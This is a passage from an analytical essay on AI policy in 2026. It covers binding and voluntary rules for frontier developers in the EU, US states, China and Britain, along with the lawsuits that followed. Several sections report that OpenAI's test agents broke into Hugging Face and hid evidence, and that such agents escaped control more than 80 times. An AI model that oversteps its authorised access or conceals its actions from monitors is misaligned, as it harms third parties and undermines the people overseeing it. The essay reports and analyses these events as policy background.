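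The forecasters at the AI Futures Project doubt that this would be enough. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try hard for an international deal. If China insisted on racing, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. Despite their many other disagreements, Trump and Lifland both think that the length of the lead limits what the United States can do alone.

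Alberto reports that Beijing dismissed Amodei's plan as a "Cold War playbook", and that the state-run Global Times called it an attempt to keep an American monopoly on advanced AI through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". China does have grounds for suspicion, because under the plan it would have to accept limits on AI while being denied the chips to catch up. An agreement on those terms would freeze the American lead and deepen the distributional conflict between the two countries.

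A narrower agreement seems possible. In a footnote to the November essay, Amodei praised the White House for taking steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Both governments would gain from knowing that an attack came from a runaway system and was not deliberate, so neither has much reason to defect. But Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, thinks the coordination needed for an actual slowdown is "highly unrealistic" in the current state of the world.

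Some American lawmakers want to go much further than Amodei. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, responded to the November essay by calling for a ban on AI "too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban such AI. Amodei considers even a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first and because he believes companies can build it safely.

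### Who would write the rules

Many critics suspect the companies of asking for rules that would protect them from competitors. David Sacks, formerly the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of this in 2025 and called it a strategy of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over the rules meant to restrain it. If audits, reports and evaluators cost $50 million a year, they would take 0.25% of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion, but 25% for one that earns $200 million. Restrictions on Chinese rivals would also benefit Anthropic's business.

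The timing of Amodei's second essay added to the suspicion, because he published it eleven days after Anthropic had raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public. In October a bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress leaked, and critics found it weak, partly because developers might pay the evaluators who judged them.

Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, objected to the September plan for similar reasons. A few powerful companies in one country would agree on the standards and on how fast the technology should advance. Gomez did not want the rules to come from "a small group of commercially aligned companies" with a waiver from competition law. He has an interest in objecting because Cohere is a competitor, but companies that may lawfully agree to slow down could also use the agreement to keep prices high.

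The economist Alex Tabarrok rejects the charge of regulatory capture. He argues that real capture happens over years and mostly in private, whereas the debate over AI regulation is public and people are largely wary of the industry. OpenAI answered that federal rules should apply only to the few companies with the most powerful models and should leave open models alone. A threshold based on capability would exempt most small firms, but it could cover a small firm that invented a much cheaper way to train a powerful model.

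Amodei's proposals would also be expensive for Anthropic. The waiting period would delay its use of its own best models, and continued liability would leave it open to lawsuits. A company interested only in keeping competitors out would probably have asked for a licence to operate and protection from lawsuits. Still, a rule that costs a company money can give it an advantage if it costs rivals more.

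A related objection is that companies should not choose who audits them. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, said that until companies make their commitments firm and public, independent auditors would be a "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled" arrangement. The Hugging Face inquiry supports this. OpenAI decided what the investigators could see and for how long, and the investigators acknowledged in a footnote that their work depends on good relations with companies. They may have been completely frank, but investigators who need companies' permission to examine future incidents have a reason to soften their criticism.

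METR has proposed that independent researchers lead or closely review investigations of the worst incidents, with enough access to run the models and study their training data. Amodei's second principle would go further and give the job to government agencies or licensed testers. In September he had already called on governments to require other developers to admit evaluators, as Anthropic had promised to do. Until a law requires this, each company can still choose which evaluators to admit.

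### Whether the incidents caused the calls

People were asking for limits on AI long before July 2026. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that called for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful models, and for governments to impose one if companies would not. That May, Altman told a Senate committee that the government should license developers of powerful models, and Amodei testified in July 2023. No major failure had prompted this, and the immediate result was the White House's voluntary commitments. Amodei now thinks a pause would have made little sense then, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers from models that weak. He compares research on those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

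The table shows how the two leading companies' positions changed around the break-in.

| | Before the break-in | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2025: a federal duty to publish safety policies. June 2026: a framework for federal law | September: evaluators inside companies and a coordinated slowdown. November: waiting periods, and the power to block training |
| OpenAI | June 2026: mandatory federal tests, but no power to block a model, and a federal law that overrides state laws | September: binding requirements, mandatory incident reports and support for four state bills. November: a ceiling on capability |

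Anthropic clearly wanted a law before the break-in. In June 2025 Amodei argued in the New York Times that companies might stop disclosing their safety work as models became more powerful and their incentives changed, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*. He was applying the reasoning of the hypothesis a year before anything had visibly gone wrong. In June 2026 he complained again about slow lawmakers in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. The bill that leaked in October would let the government block a model that posed an imminent risk of disaster. Anthropic says the bill reflects what it had advocated since June, so even the power to block was not a response to the break-in.

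OpenAI moved further. In June it had already proposed compulsory federal tests, but said the testing agency should not approve or block models, as thezvi describes in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*. Within three months it was backing state laws it had fought. The break-in was its own, it faced legal and political trouble, and rules for everyone had become more attractive than blame for OpenAI alone.

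The calls for binding rules were also a response to the prospect of AI that speeds up its own development. Lehane gave it as a reason for such rules, Amodei put it ahead of the break-in, and Anthropic had cited it in June when it asked the major developers to consider a coordinated pause. Some of these calls would probably have come even if the agents had never reached Hugging Face, though later or in milder form.

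The incident probably mattered most to legislators, who had less direct experience of how quickly AI was improving. Subramanyam said it could prompt legislation, and within weeks senators from both parties proposed forms of oversight. A committee can check the dates and logs of an attack on a real company and question witnesses, whereas acting on an argument about future self-improvement requires trusting a forecast.

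## What AI rules have become binding

By the time OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face on 21 July 2026, the European Union, China and three American states had passed laws covering general-purpose AI models. None of the five has since passed a law limiting how powerful a model a developer may train.

### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act came into force in August 2024. Parts of it are command-and-control regulation. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine practices that the Act bans outright, including social scoring and, from December 2026, apps that make fake nude images of people.

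The Act's duties for general-purpose models leave more to the companies' discretion. Every developer must document its model and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer of such a model must also test it for dangers, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. But the Act does not specify the tests or how low the risk must be.

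A code of practice fills some of this gap. Independent experts appointed by the Commission drafted it with companies, researchers and campaigners, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Signatories promise to write their own safety frameworks, decide in advance which risks they will not accept, and send the frameworks to the AI Office, the Commission unit that supervises these models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety, and Meta refused to sign. The Act still applies to Meta, which must show in some other way that it complies.

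The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models are a compromise. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy wanted developers of these models to regulate themselves through codes of conduct, with no penalties at first, while the European Parliament wanted binding duties. The Act imposes binding duties but leaves much of the detail to a code, a form of co-regulation.

Developers have had these duties since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). It can now fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. So the EU can issue binding orders when a company's own framework fails.

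The EU has postponed a different part of the Act, the rules for "high-risk" uses of AI such as hiring, credit scoring and policing. Most of these rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026 but will now apply from 2 December 2027, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). For AI inside products such as toys and medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. The same amendment strengthened the AI Office, which can now inspect companies and charge them up to 5% of their average daily turnover for each day an infringement continues.

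The delay may exempt some systems for good. According to Soares (2026), in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, a hiring tool that goes on sale before the new date may never have to comply unless its maker changes it substantially. That gives companies a reason to release their riskiest products early. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, also criticises the amendment, but she thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too strict and that the EU has only delayed them instead of fixing them.

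### Three American states

California's law came first. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European figure, and puts its heaviest duties on those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. These large developers must:

- publish a safety framework that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, and comply with it
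- publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new model
- send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally
- give employees an anonymous way to report dangers

All the developers the law covers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. They may not make misleading statements about catastrophic risk or retaliate against safety staff who report serious dangers. Only the state's attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation.

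The law defines catastrophic risk as the chance that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. It does not set an acceptable level for that risk. A company must describe its own thresholds in a framework, and it can break the law by failing to follow that framework. Héritier and Lehmkuhl call this regulated self-regulation.

A company can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, and nothing in the law forbids such a change. The law therefore makes it riskier to break a promise but not much harder to weaken one, so a cautious lawyer has good reason to advise a company to promise less.

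SB 53's penalty is also small, at most $1 million per violation. A company with a yearly revenue of $20 billion earns that in about 26 minutes. Suppose the company would gain $50 million by skipping a safety test and releasing a model a month early, and has a 50% chance of being caught. A fine would have to exceed $100 million to deter it. SB 53's maximum for a single violation is far lower, while the EU's maximum for the same company would be $600 million.

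New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, copies most of this. According to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, developers will have 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days, and will pay up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. A new office in the state's financial regulator will receive the reports and can add reporting requirements. By September the office had made its first full-time hire, as Spangler (2026) reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, and the governor suggested that the state might also require a "kill switch". The office opened its register in November, and Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) gives 1 January as the deadline for developers to sign up.

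Illinois followed on 6 July 2026. The main new requirement, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*, is a yearly independent audit of each large developer. The audits, frameworks and incident reports become compulsory only in 2028. As with Responsible Care, the auditors will check whether a company follows its own plan, which may be weak. But they must send their full reports to the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general, who can sue, whereas Responsible Care's auditors had no such authority behind them.

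These laws reach beyond the three states because they apply to any developer whose models people there can use. Legislators quoted in WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) estimate that the states have about 20% of the American population and 40% of the country's AI market. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* calls the laws a de facto national framework, and OpenAI wrote its May governance document to match that framework.

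Two of the states first considered laws that would have controlled developers' conduct more directly. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have prohibited the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of severe harm, and its fines were ten times as high as those in the final version. New York's governor negotiated the weaker terms before the act became law.

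### China and Britain

China's rules come closest to command and control. Since August 2023, any company wanting to offer the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion has had to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the government. The service's output must reflect "core socialist values", and officials can suspend a service that breaks the rules. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content.

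The main purpose of these rules is to control information, and they did not follow the failure of a voluntary scheme. They exempt research and development that is not offered to the public, so they would not cover a test like the one that led to the Hugging Face break-in. The State Council, China's cabinet, put a general AI law on its legislative plan in 2023, but China has not yet passed one.

Britain has no law on frontier models. The Labour Party won the 2024 election on a manifesto that promised binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models, but the government now wants an international agreement before it brings a bill to Parliament. The AI Security Institute therefore still tests models only when companies submit them. An international agreement would avoid binding only British companies, but it would also give a say to every government that would lose from it,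 the same obstacle that kept the EU's employment policy non-binding.

### How much of this is command and control

| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | What it requires | Maximum penalty | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Binding and enforceable | Test models, reduce risks, report incidents | 3% of turnover or €15 million | Co-regulation, with power to withdraw a model |
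| California, SB 53 | Binding | Publish and follow one's own framework, report incidents | $1 million per violation | Co-regulation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Binding from January 2027 | The same, and register | $1 million, then $3 million | Co-regulation |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Binding in stages, 2027 and 2028 | The same, with yearly audits | Civil action by the state | Co-regulation |
| China, generative AI rules | Binding | Pass an assessment before offering a service to the public | Suspension of the service | Command and control |
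| White House accord | Voluntary | Internal controls and an outside auditor | None | Soft coordination |
| FRONTIER Act, US Congress | Bill | Publish a framework, report incidents, accept outside reviews | $1 million per violation per day in the June draft | Co-regulation |
| California's November proposals | Recommendations | Meet state standards, shut down a model on order | Not yet set | Command and control |

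The binding Western rules for frontier models mostly turn the companies' own safety frameworks into legal duties. Before 2026 a company could ignore its framework without breaking any law, but now it can be fined for making a misleading statement about it. Regulators can still rarely order a particular safeguard. Even in Europe, the Commission would first have to show that the developer's own measures were inadequate.

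The proposals after July go further. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) sets out recommendations that Newsom released on 18 November. The state, rather than the companies, would set baseline standards, and independent testers would check models throughout training, development and deployment. The state could order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of AI to build more powerful AI. These recommendations are not law, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor and the legislature will decide whether to adopt them.

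### Washington's bills and the fight over state laws

Congress has spent more effort on stopping state laws than on replacing them. The House passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation in May 2025, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. A second attempt, through the yearly defence bill, also failed, as Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports. Thirty-six state attorneys general from both parties had written to Congress to oppose it, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025).

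President Trump then tried to override state AI laws without Congress. His executive order of December 2025 created a task force to challenge those laws in court and threatened to withhold federal money from states whose laws the administration considered onerous, according to Mondaq's *New York Laws "RAISE" The Bar In Addressing AI Safety*. An executive order can't cancel a state law as an act of Congress can. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the effort had stalled in the courts by June 2026.

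That month Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft that combined the two aims. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have had to publish safety plans and let licensed auditors check them every six months, with access to company records, staff and systems. In return, states would have lost for three years the power to regulate how companies build models. Trade unions and consumer groups rejected the draft within hours.

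The safety rules became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that its sponsors introduced it on 23 July and that no part of the package had reached a vote of the full House by mid-September. The sponsors had split the package into eleven bills because a single bill would have needed to pass through as many as eight committees. In the Senate, negotiators were drafting a bill that would give AI companies a duty of care, meaning a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid harm. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, the draft would also override state laws and let the government block a model. Anthropic's leaked draft includes a narrower power to block models.

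The November 2026 elections changed the prospects by giving Democrats at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats from January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports that Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that it overrides only weaker state laws, and may go ahead without Obernolte. The new version would also require disclosure and audits when companies use AI to build better AI.

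It will still need Republican votes. Most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate, and Congress can override a presidential veto only with two-thirds of both houses, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. Trump still opposed federal legislation in September.

### Which rules came before the incidents

| Date | Measure | Who it binds |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | China's generative AI rules take effect | Companies serving the Chinese public |
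| August 2024 | EU AI Act enters into force | Developers, from 2025 |
| September 2025 | California's SB 53 | Developers |
| December 2025 | New York's RAISE Act (final text March 2026) | Developers, from 2027 |
| 6 July 2026 | Illinois's SB 315 | Developers, from 2027 |
| **21 July 2026** | **OpenAI discloses the break-in** | |
| 23 July | FRONTIER Act introduced | Nobody yet |
| 27 July | EU postpones its high-risk rules | Companies get more time |
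| 9 September | California's laws on AI auditors | Mostly auditors |
| 18 September | California governor's order | State agencies |
| 29 September | White House accord | Nobody |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI | OpenAI, if the court agrees |
| 18 November | California's recommendations | Nobody yet |

All the binding safety duties for frontier developers in the table date from before the break-in, so the incidents can't have caused these laws. The Illinois legislature passed its law in May, and the governor signed it 15 days before OpenAI's disclosure. The FRONTIER Act came two days after the disclosure, but it developed from the June draft. The European Parliament had approved the postponement in June, and the EU did not reconsider it after OpenAI's disclosure.

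California's two laws on AI auditors are the best candidates for a binding response to the incidents, though legislators had introduced both bills in 2025. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports that one sets up a framework for independent bodies that assess AI systems, and the other creates a register of auditors with standards for their independence. Neither law requires frontier developers to hire an auditor. The governor's order nine days later has a clearer link to the incidents. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that he issued it amid alarm over rogue AI and that it revived parts of the bill he had vetoed in 2024.

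The White House responded to the summer's incidents with another voluntary accord. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* points out the contrast in the last days of September, when AI executives in Washington endorsed self-regulation while Newsom was deciding which of the California legislature's AI bills to sign. Nationally, publicised AI failures have so far led to new pledges, as they did in the cocoa industry.

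This counts against the simple form of the hypothesis, but the earlier laws offer it some support. In SB 53 the California legislature noted that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but it found that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient" and concluded that reporting had to be mandatory. However, few voters would have noticed these gaps in reporting, and the legislature was at least as worried about what future models might do. The EU agreed on its duties for general-purpose models in December 2023, five months after the first White House commitments and before anyone could say whether companies had kept them.

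SB 53 was in force when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, but it is doubtful whether the law required OpenAI to report the attack. Its definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale, and the break-in caused none of these. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and the deception did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. The agents hid evidence, and OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not deceit, so lawyers could argue either way. OpenAI disclosed the attack publicly two days after it noticed the suspicious activity, much sooner than the 15 days the law allows for reporting.

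Even compulsory reports may not reach the public. SB 53 exempts them from the state's public records law, and the yearly summary that the state must publish from 2027 will be anonymized. Officials may send the full reports to legislators, who will see more failures than they do now.

### Lawsuits as a source of binding duties

A court can bind a company without a new statute. On 16 November California sued OpenAI over the break-in, under two long-standing bodies of law. The state argues that OpenAI's public statements about safety were misleading, which would violate California's ban on unfair and fraudulent business practices, and that the company's unsafe testing is a public nuisance, meaning a harm to the community at large. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the complaint lists the break-in among more than 80 occasions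 when OpenAI reported losing control of its agents during tests. No court has ruled on these claims.

The attorney general, Rob Bonta, blamed "an internal culture at OpenAI that prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). He was accusing OpenAI of cutting corners to compete, which the hypothesis would predict. OpenAI answered that the state was singling it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If both are right, a judgment against OpenAI alone would leave its rivals under the same pressures.

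The fines would probably matter least. The state is asking for $2,500 per violation, which would come to $200,000 for each defendant if each of the 80 incidents counts as one violation, though a court might count them differently. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* reports that the suit would force the company to monitor its agents and secure its test environments. Such an order would prescribe conduct more directly than SB 53 does, but it would bind only OpenAI and could take years.

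Other states have sued OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT users. Florida sued first, on 1 June, seven weeks before the disclosure, according to the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026). PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the complaint has ten counts, seeks up to $10,000 per violation and names Altman personally. At least eight states were suing by November. Their complaints concern children, bad medical advice and encouragement of self-harm, so the states are responding to a different failure.

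Voluntary pledges also have some legal force, because companies can be sued for misleading statements. This makes signing a pledge riskier, which should make the pledges companies do sign more reliable, and also vaguer.

### Why legislation has been slow

Whether the response has been slow depends on the comparison. Congress took 22 months to pass the Dodd-Frank Act after the SEC closed its voluntary programme, and the EU took 11 years to replace the carmakers' pledge with binding rules. Less than five months have passed since the break-in, but people have asked for federal rules on powerful models since 2023. Three explanations for the delay lead to different predictions.

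Rivalry with China should make national governments more reluctant to regulate AI than states or provinces, because national governments are responsible for defence. It should also make them accept rules that burden developers little, such as publishing a safety plan, before rules that slow development. The American record fits both predictions, since states acted while the federal government did not, and every American law so far imposes only a light burden. China is harder to explain this way because it is in the same race and regulated early, though it regulated services offered to the public and not development. The EU also gave competitiveness as a reason for its delay, even though it has few leading developers to hold back.

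Lobbying would explain why costly provisions disappear from bills before they pass, as they did in California and New York. Illinois's governor, JB Pritzker, blamed it for inaction in Washington, where he said many politicians were "captive to special interests". Campaign groups cited by Soares found that business groups attended 69% of the European Commission's meetings in 2025 and non-governmental organisations attended 16%. But if lobbying by the leading developers were the main obstacle, bills should advance once those developers support them. That seems to have happened in Illinois, where OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill and the House passed it unanimously, although TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that auditors would have to make highly subjective judgements. Bills have not advanced in Congress, although OpenAI has asked for binding requirements since September.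 Other companies may still be lobbying against them.

Disagreement over state powers should produce a stalemate even among people who agree on the safety rules. Sam Liccardo, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, said in September that both large developers and safety advocates already supported disclosure, transparency and outside audits. The June draft contained all three, but opponents focused on its freeze on state laws. This looks like a Battle of the Sexes, in which both sides want a federal law but prefer different ones. Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI* shows that even Republican proposals differ. A Senate draft from March 2026 would override state laws only where they conflict with it, while Obernolte's would have frozen state laws across a whole field.

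What happens to Trahan's new version could help distinguish these explanations. If disagreement over state powers was the main obstacle, the bill will probably attract wider support in 2027 because it leaves stricter state laws alone. If lobbying was the main obstacle, committees will probably remove the bill's audits or penalties. If the bill passes largely intact and the president vetoes it to stay ahead of China, rivalry was the strongest obstacle, at least in the White House.
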